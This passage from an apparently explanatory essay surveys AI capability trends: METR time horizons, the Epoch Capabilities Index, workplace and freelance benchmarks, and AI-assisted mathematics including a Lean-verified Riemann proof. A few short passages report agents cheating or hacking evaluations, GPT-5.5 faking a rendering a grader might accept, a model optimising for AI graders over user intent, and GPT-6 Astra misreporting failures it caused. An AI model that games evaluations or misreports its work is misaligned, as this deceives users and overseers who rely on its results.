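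These last two figures are weak evidence of how reliable Opus 4.5 was, because they depend on the success rate following a logistic curve even for very short tasks. Fithian's results suggest that it doesn't, since task length hardly affects difficulty between the 95% and 80% horizons. A small change in the measured success rate there could move the 95% horizon from 2 minutes to 20.

Faulty tasks can also lower a model's score. If scoring errors rejected correct answers on 5% of the short tasks, even a perfect model would get only 95% of them. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, whose human completion times are harder to measure, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

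### Objections to the time horizon

The January suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them; the other times are estimates. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so there was little evidence of what it couldn't do, and as a result its confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

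Indirect estimates of longer horizons differ widely. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview from its scores on other benchmarks, while *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates 87 hours. Both exceed the longest task in METR's suite, which takes about 30 hours. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release but does not consider the results robust. It accepts that it needs more long tasks. Adding 17 of them in January lowered the top of Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

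Another objection, made by Witkin in *Against the METR graph*, is that METR compares AI with an extremely small and biased sample of people. METR thinks the times it records for people are probably too long, because its contractors know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. But it averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are.

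In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum user ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated how much errors in the human task times matter. Accounting for failed human attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

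The objection that matters most to the forecast is that METR's tasks are too tidy. Software scores all of them, none involves working with other people, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR largely agrees with the description of its tasks. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. But it replies that horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, although from very different levels. That supports the growth rate, but predicting when AI could do a particular job also requires knowing how long the horizon is in that field.

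Agents also sometimes cheat. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes runs on long tasks that appeared successful, but in which the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. Any cheating they miss makes the measured time horizon too long.

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects both to the 50% standard and to measuring difficulty by human time. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects a similar trend at higher levels of reliability. Recent models have made this less certain. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% but on or slightly below it at 80%. The 80% horizon is the better guide where mistakes are serious or hard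 to spot, and it is weaker evidence of a new acceleration in 2026.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) relies less on any one set of tasks. According to Todd, it combines 37 benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch AI uses a method related to the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which each model has an ability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

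1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Software searches for the ability of each model, and the difficulty and steepness of each benchmark, that together best reproduce all the known scores. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra can be compared even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks, as long as models in between were tested on some of the benchmarks used for each of them.

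The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. On any one benchmark, each extra point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. An extra point doesn't necessarily make the model more useful by the same amount each time.

Leading models' scores on Epoch AI's index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI thinks progress sped up in early 2024, and puts the rate since late 2024 at about 14 points a year. Scores on OpenAI's own version of the index have risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The small difference between these rates is weak evidence of further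 acceleration, because the rates come from different versions of the index and cover different periods.

A single model can easily look like a new trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did. On Anthropic's version of the index, it scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, a gain that would normally have taken about six months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic calculated how much faster its models' scores were growing: 1.86 times as fast as before if the change began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend line.

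Todd suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been an unusually large model, since it cost about five times as much to use. A later METR investigation gives stronger evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. It estimated that scores there have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

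### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

It is hard to show that an apparent upward bend in a graph is more than noise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for a bend by comparing how well different curves would have predicted the capabilities of later models.

The study used four measures of capability:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath
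- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of them.

| Curve | Pattern of progress |
|---|---|
| Global linear | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line that may bend once, at whatever date fits best |
| Log-augmented linear | Gains that increase slowly |
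| Quadratic | Gains that increase by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Gains that increase as a power of time |
| Exponential | Gains that increase by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | Gains that grow without limit as a certain date approaches |

The study used the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so a straight line means that the length of tasks is growing exponentially. The exponential curve would mean that the doubling time is also shrinking.

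Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models only and used it to predict the later ones. It then added one more model to the early group and repeated this. It judged each curve mainly by the average size of its errors over the following six months. This is a fairer test than seeing which curve best fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit past results closely and still predict badly.

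The researchers repeated the comparison with four versions of the data. One included only models that had set a record, and another included only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also left out individual results to see whether the ranking changed. Their main conclusions held in all four versions.

Progress on the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line from 2023. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted the data best. In that fit, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models had. But several upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate.

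The reasoning split implies that progress moved from one steady rate to a faster one, while the upward-bending curves imply that it keeps speeding up. Good predictions from the split therefore support the claim that progress sped up, but not necessarily that it is still speeding up.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted the data best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work. Only about a year of WeirdML data comes from before reasoning models, which also makes a change of pace hard to detect.

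The three measures that sped up all lean towards programming and mathematics, where developers can use reinforcement learning most easily, so they do not independently confirm an acceleration. Epoch AI itself warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The study is also better at detecting acceleration than slowdown, because most of its curves can only run straight or bend upwards.

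*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis written after METR's January update, predicted a slowdown. It estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year but expected them to return to the older pace in 2026 or 2027. Like Ord, it argued that reinforcement learning could grow very quickly only while it used a small share of compute. The ECI hadn't shown a slowdown by September 2026, when Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 had 13 months earlier. The prediction could still come true in 2027.

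### How saturation hides changes of pace

In about 14 months, AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, to solving nearly all of it. When the set launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, by QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (42 of 43 problems) in September 2026, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

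Scores like these can't show whether progress was steady. Suppose all the problems were equally difficult and ability rose by the same amount in each of five periods. Under the formula Epoch AI uses for its indices, the score would rise from 5% to 17%, 43%, 74%, 92% and 98%. The gain per period would grow from 12 points to 31 and then shrink to 6. A reader could mistake the growing gains for acceleration and the shrinking ones for a sign that AI was approaching a limit.

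Errors in a test can also make scores level off below 100%. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, even a perfect model loses the point, because its correct answer is marked wrong. In June 2026 Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the original 50 problems in Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43, so the 5% and the 97.6% come from slightly different tests.

Combining many benchmarks, as the ECI does, reduces the problem of saturation but doesn't remove it. The index still needs some questions that the best models get wrong, and so does METR's time horizon.

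### Measurements from late 2026

*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this kind of work shows how misleading METR's trend has become. He uses ECI scores to extend METR's results and projects an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data, which is about 12 minutes. The gap is still 33-fold when he compares the same models on both measures. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

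Naam argues persuasively that METR's figures were far longer than the normal working tasks an agent could do alone. The size of the gap is less certain, because 26.7 hours is a projection beyond the range that METR considers reliable. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they now hand over harder work, the success rates understate the progress. Some real tasks may also be impossible as specified, which would keep success rates low even for a very good agent.

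The same data give more support to METR's growth rate. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's figures, with each group of tasks placed at its midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, so it doubled about every five months. The 80% horizon hardly changes, which agrees with Naam. The calculation is very rough because it uses only two figures per month, and the 80% result extends the curve far below the two-hour tasks. Still, it suggests that agents have become able to complete much longer real tasks some of the time without becoming dependable on short ones.

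METR has also started to test less clearly defined work. According to Newsroom America, its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. This gives a baseline for later tests, but it doesn't show how fast models are improving at the task or how close they are to succeeding.

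## In which domains do people still do better?

Models have also improved quickly outside programming and mathematics, though often from much lower levels. Skilled people still do better at carrying out most freelance projects from start to finish, at office work that depends on scattered information, and at varied physical work such as housekeeping.

### Time horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates 50% time horizons from public scores on nine existing benchmarks. Many of these scores were a single percentage for the whole test. For these, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on its own tasks, and worked out which horizon would produce the score. The individual estimates are therefore rough.

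On science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons ranged from about 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, in which an agent operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. At that rate, computer use was about two years behind, because a 50-fold gain takes between five and six doublings.

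Self-driving improved much more slowly. METR found that the distance Tesla's driving software covers before a person has to take over doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a 50-fold gain would take more than nine years. But Tesla's software may not show the best that neural networks can do, since METR thought Tesla's competitor Waymo was probably far ahead and had not published the necessary data.

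METR found no field in which time horizons were clearly growing slower than exponentially. That is some evidence for the forecast, but the sample leaves out most work. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and these benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. METR also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. Computer use was the only field with very short horizons, so METR couldn't tell whether fields where models are weak usually catch up or stagnate.

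### Computer use since 2025

AI systems have since caught up with people on short computer tasks. The original OSWorld test consists of simple tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People complete roughly 73% of them, and the best systems of 2025 scored a little over 40%, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI*. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 75% on a corrected version of the test.

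*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) replaces these jobs with 108 professional workflows that run across several programs. The median workflow takes a person about 1.6 hours, about 50 times as long as one of the earlier jobs. Agents lose track of constraints, forget information they found earlier, miss changes that aren't visible on the screen and fail to check their work, according to the summary in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

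The test reports full completion, which counts only tasks done entirely correctly, and partial completion, which gives credit for each verified step. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% full completion and 53.3% partial completion for its largest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6%, at roughly 40 minutes a task, but this is comparable with Qwen's 21.2% only if it measures full completion.

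Qwen's model fully completed 21% of 1.6-hour tasks, which implies a horizon of about 20 minutes if success falls with task length as METR assumed. In March 2025 the horizon for computer use was between one and two and a half minutes, so it has doubled about every four to six months. This is only weak evidence that computer use has stayed on METR's trend, because the two tests contain different tasks and Qwen's model may not be the best.

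### GDPval

Two projects compare AI directly with paid professionals. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and produced the human answers. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the human and AI answers without knowing which was which.

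At launch in September 2025, the graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional in about 48% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4. Taken alone, those figures would suggest that AI already outperforms people in much office work.

GDPval's human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, so a narrow win in a single comparison means little. The larger problem is that each GDPval task includes all the information needed to complete it, while in most jobs finding that information is a large part of the work.

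### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 complete freelance projects that clients had paid for, including animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs, data analysis and web applications. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

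The best agent automated 2.5% of projects at launch in October 2025. Nearly half of the failed projects contained amateurish work, and more than a third were incomplete. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best rate at 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be from about 12% to 21%.

Better models produced only part of the increase. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also describes improved agent software and a second AI agent that criticises each draft until the first agent fixes it. The spending limit per project also rose from $30 to $50, or $150 for Fable 5.

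### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5 matched or beat professionals in about 39% of comparisons on GDPval but automated only 1.7% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Since the model was the same, most of the difference must come from the tests.

Much of the difference between AI's results on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably comes from what the AI has to produce. GDPval's tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which a model can write as text or code. Many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects require 3D models, video or technical drawings, so the agent has to operate specialised software and judge the result by eye. The early successes on the Remote Labor Index support this explanation, because they included report writing and data retrieval, which resemble GDPval's tasks.

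The standards also differ. On GDPval, a model's answer can win because the professional's answer was mediocre. The Remote Labor Index uses human work that passed a quality review as its reference, and evaluators know which version is the reference. A project usually fails if a file is missing or a video stops early, however good the rest is.

On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which skilled people do quickly.

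Neither test covers a whole job. The Remote Labor Index excludes physical labour, direct contact with clients and work whose results take a long time to appear, so an automation rate of 15.8% doesn't mean AI can do 15.8% of all remote work.

### Office work in late 2026

In November 2026 Kahn wrote in Fortune that many models "remain poor at basic office tasks". Several recent tests support his claim, although some of the tasks in them are far from basic.

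GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tests models in simulated workplaces across 11 fields. In one task, the model has to work through about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

*Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes the Multimodal Knowledge Agent test (MKA), from Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis. Experts from 83 occupations helped create its 200 tasks, each of which would take a specialist three to eight hours. In one task, the agent receives the plans, sections and elevations of a five-storey building and must prepare a presentation on every door or window that doesn't match across the drawings.

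UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports on ShellBench, which tests agents on personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts. In 79.5% of attempts at one task, agents failed to account for a child who needed picking up from school. In another task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to employees, but that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about those models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models,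 including two newer leading models, and none met Epoch's standard.

| Test | Published | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own work | October 2026 | Criteria met | 65% |
| MKA | November 2026 | Harder criteria met, weighted | 56.6% |
| ShellBench | November 2026 | Tasks completed in all three attempts | Under 50% |
| GDPx | November 2026 | Tasks passed | 12% |

AI models score much better when graded on the share of criteria they meet than on the share of tasks where they meet every criterion. AA-Briefcase, a test from June 2026, is built from thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the test's criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks.

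A partly correct answer can still save time. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* describes a test from April 2026 in which bankers judged none of the AI's work fit to send to a client, but more than half said they would use it as a starting point. The value of such work depends on how easily someone can find the mistakes. In a Microsoft study reported in Futurism's *Microsoft AI Researchers Just Discovered Something*, leading models corrupted an average of 25% of document content during complex assignments. Someone would have to check the whole document to find such errors.

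### Robots

Robots are further behind. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by Stanford researchers, a simulated robot had to do 50 household chores, such as picking up rubbish and cooking. Teams could train their systems on 10,000 demonstrations by people controlling the robot. The winning system scored about 26%, with partial credit for unfinished chores. Robots may have improved in the year since, but real homes are also harder to work in than simulated ones.

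This gap matters a great deal for HLMI but not for Competent AGI, which leaves out physical work.

### What the weak domains have in common

Reinforcement learning is harder to use where each attempt is slow or expensive to score. Judging an animated advertisement takes an expert's time, a robot has to carry out each movement in real time, and the results of a management decision may take months to appear. Developers can therefore give a model far more practice at programming than at these kinds of work.

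AI judges would make feedback cheaper, but so far they haven't been accurate enough. The Center for AI Safety built one for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then estimated an automation rate of 17.9% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% for Opus 4.8, when human evaluators had found 6.3% and 8.3%.

One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can miss faked work. The client wanted images of a redesigned bathroom made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. Only a judge who opened the 3D file would notice. Training a model with a judge that didn't open the file would reward this kind of faking. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds very good at producing what an AI grader will like and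 poor at working out what the user wanted.

Many domains where neural networks are weak also depend on context that nobody has written down in one place. An experienced employee knows what the client disliked last time and which spreadsheet is out of date. METR's time horizons are closer to what a newcomer without such knowledge can do.

These features don't explain every result. Software can check OSWorld tasks automatically, yet computer use still lagged by two years. Logos and sound effects have no automatic check, but they were among the first freelance projects AI completed to a professional standard.

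### A later point on the same trend, or a different problem?

Optimists can argue that the weak domains are following the same path as programming, a few years behind. Computer use, for example, started far behind programming and has improved at a similar rate. Scores on finished work may also rise suddenly after a long period of poor results, because when a task has many criteria or many steps, small gains in accuracy on each one can greatly raise the chance of getting them all right. Epoch AI has already dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its own work.

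Sceptics can reply that some criteria are much harder than others. The criteria that models fail may mostly require judgement, and progress on the easier ones is little evidence of progress on these. The Remote Labor Index also gives no support for extending METR's trend to freelance work, because its longer projects aren't harder for AI. A model could reach a time horizon of a month in programming without being able to transcribe a song.

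I think the evidence favours those who expect neural networks to outperform people at computer use, but it leaves the question open for work that depends on judgement or physical skill. Most tests of such work are less than a year old, and a single low score can't show whether neural networks are catching up.

Researchers could get better evidence by repeating the same tests on several generations of models, with human graders, fixed budgets and separate results for each field. If the weak domains are following the same trend as the strong ones, scores should rise even where developers have no automatic check to train on. If the weak domains pose a different problem, the gains should stay concentrated in work that can be checked automatically. Researchers could also give models the same task twice, once with the relevant facts collected and once with them scattered across thousands of files,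 to find out how much of the weakness comes from missing context.

On the Remote Labor Index, the odds that the best agent would complete a project rose about sevenfold in the eight months after launch. If they rise sevenfold again, the best agent will complete about 58% of projects in early 2027. A rate still near 20%, with the same budget and agent software, would suggest that much of the first increase came from a better set-up or from agents completing the easiest projects.

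## Is AI making useful discovery faster?

Tests of office and freelance work measure how well AI does jobs that people already know how to do. Discovery is harder because nobody has the answer yet.

To show that AI is making useful discovery faster, we would need to find a rising rate of useful discoveries that would have come later without AI. A list of successes isn't enough, because it leaves out failed attempts and can't show what people would have found anyway. The evidence is now strong in mathematics, where AI has helped settle problems that people had failed to solve for decades. In natural science it is strong only for a few well-defined tasks, and for science as a whole it is weak.

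### Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. GPT-5 found solutions to ten of them in published papers that Bloom didn't know about, and in October 2025 an OpenAI executive wrongly announced that the model had solved them. The search was useful, but it added nothing new to mathematics.

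Tony Feng and colleagues gave a fuller account of a similar effort in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), because they counted the failures. They tried a Google DeepMind system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of its candidate solutions and found that 137 were fundamentally wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't answer the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 13 answered the intended question, but eight of those problems already had solutions in the literature. The other five solutions were apparently new, though Feng's team thought the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

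A fixed set of problems, such as the 68 open Erdős problems that Epoch AI has collected, also lets researchers compare successive models. Models tend to solve the easiest problems first, so even a steady rate of solutions would be a sign of improvement.

Within months, AI solved more important problems. In May 2026, it disproved an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years, according to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, an essay otherwise sceptical of AI mathematics.

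### The fluid equations and OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In September 2026, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released papers showing that some of the equations for fluids subject to a smooth outside force can break down. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem that also includes a force. The official description of the prize problem allows for a breakdown that involves such a force.

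A dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The dispute doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct. But mathematicians were reaching similar results at the same time, so it is hard to say how much sooner the answer came because of OpenAI's agents.

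These results are also less secure than the later proof of the Riemann hypothesis. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reports that people have not yet verified OpenAI's solution with the same confidence. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper claiming that a flow can break down with no outside force. Their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not released at the time, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

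On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs that software could check, and according to TNW, OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors. The number of manuscripts alone doesn't show the model's success rate, and it counts minor and major results equally.

One of the major results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says that it uses many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. Combining known ideas can therefore produce major results, even if Yuan Cao is right that language models miss truly new ones.

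### What the Riemann hypothesis says

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied what is now called the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. Its zeros, the inputs at which its value is 0, are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann's hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that their real parts are all below some fixed number less than 1.

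If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by little more than the square root of x. For example, there are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes below 10²⁰, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by less than 20 billion, or about one part in a hundred million.

### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he said he had found with Claude. It is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

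Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but people still have to confirm that this statement is the famous problem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day after the proof, certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct. It gives four reasons:

- Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, and experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described this work more than a year earlier.
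- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement, so he had not proved an easier one under the same name.
- Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof of their own that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

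In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT gives a detailed log of similar checks. He reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out an unproved assumption hidden in the 17 million lines. Sutherland ran the checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but the results came from the checkers, and he published the files so that anyone could repeat the checks.

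His log showed some checks still running on 22 November, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Lean's standard kernel had accepted every module separately but hadn't finished checking the full exported file, and an end-to-end check of the statement and proof together was also unfinished. An error in the proof is now very unlikely, because several separately written checkers would all have to have missed it.

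The code also proves a version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions. Sutherland notes that this version covers only Dirichlet L-functions. The conjectures about wider families remain open.

### What rests on Alpöge's account

The certificate covers the proof but not how Alpöge found it. He says that he chose the approach. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a long chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

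Nobody outside Anthropic can easily test this account, because Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out that he also works for the company, which went public that same week. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" and said a cynical reading would be false. He admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out. A mathematician has little reason to say this about his greatest result, but an Anthropic employee may have a reason to give Claude the credit.

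If the account is accurate, the proof shows what a first-rate number theorist and an AI model can do together, though it doesn't show that the model could have done it alone. It is still strong evidence that neural networks are not limited to the level of the best human mathematicians, because Alpöge says the model supplied steps that he could not.

It is harder to say how much sooner the proof came because of AI. People had failed for 167 years, which suggests the proof would have taken much longer without AI. But another mathematician released a separate claimed proof on the same day, after more than a decade of work. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's announcement forced its release. Nobody has certified this second proof the way the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's. If it is correct,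 AI brought the answer forward by much less than the 167 years of failure suggest.

### What people do not yet understand

Alpöge did not publish an ordinary paper with the proof. He first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted he was joking. Landymore gives the true length as about 60,000 pages, still far too long for anyone to read. Alpöge expects most of those pages to be unnecessary.

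James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician who won the Fields Medal, says no human fully understands the proof yet. Early reviewers think one of its core ideas is to apply methods from the Weil conjectures, a set of related theorems from a different area, to the integers. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft guide to the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Keating's first impression was that this proof, unlike the quasi-Riemann proof, used something "completely different".

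De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, so a proof nobody understands achieves little. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* likewise treats both certainty and understanding as purposes of proof. A proof without understanding does lack something, but certainty alone is still useful. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...", and all of these now hold without the condition. Understanding may also follow, since people can study an argument they know to be correct without fearing that they are wasting their time.

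The work has little use outside mathematics for now, which Yates compares to knowing the structure of the atom before nuclear power existed. He thinks producing proofs may soon stop being the bottleneck in mathematics, and that AI has overtaken people in "arguably the most difficult" kind of mental work. One collaboration isn't enough to establish this, although the hundreds of other results since September support it.

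The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, Forshaw (2026) reported on 4 December in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era". They require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute has since moved it to a list of "active" problems, according to Headtopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*, but that summary wrongly credits the proof to Michael Atiyah, so it is weak evidence. The delay reflects the prize's procedures and is no sign of an error in the proof.

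### AlphaFold and AlphaEvolve

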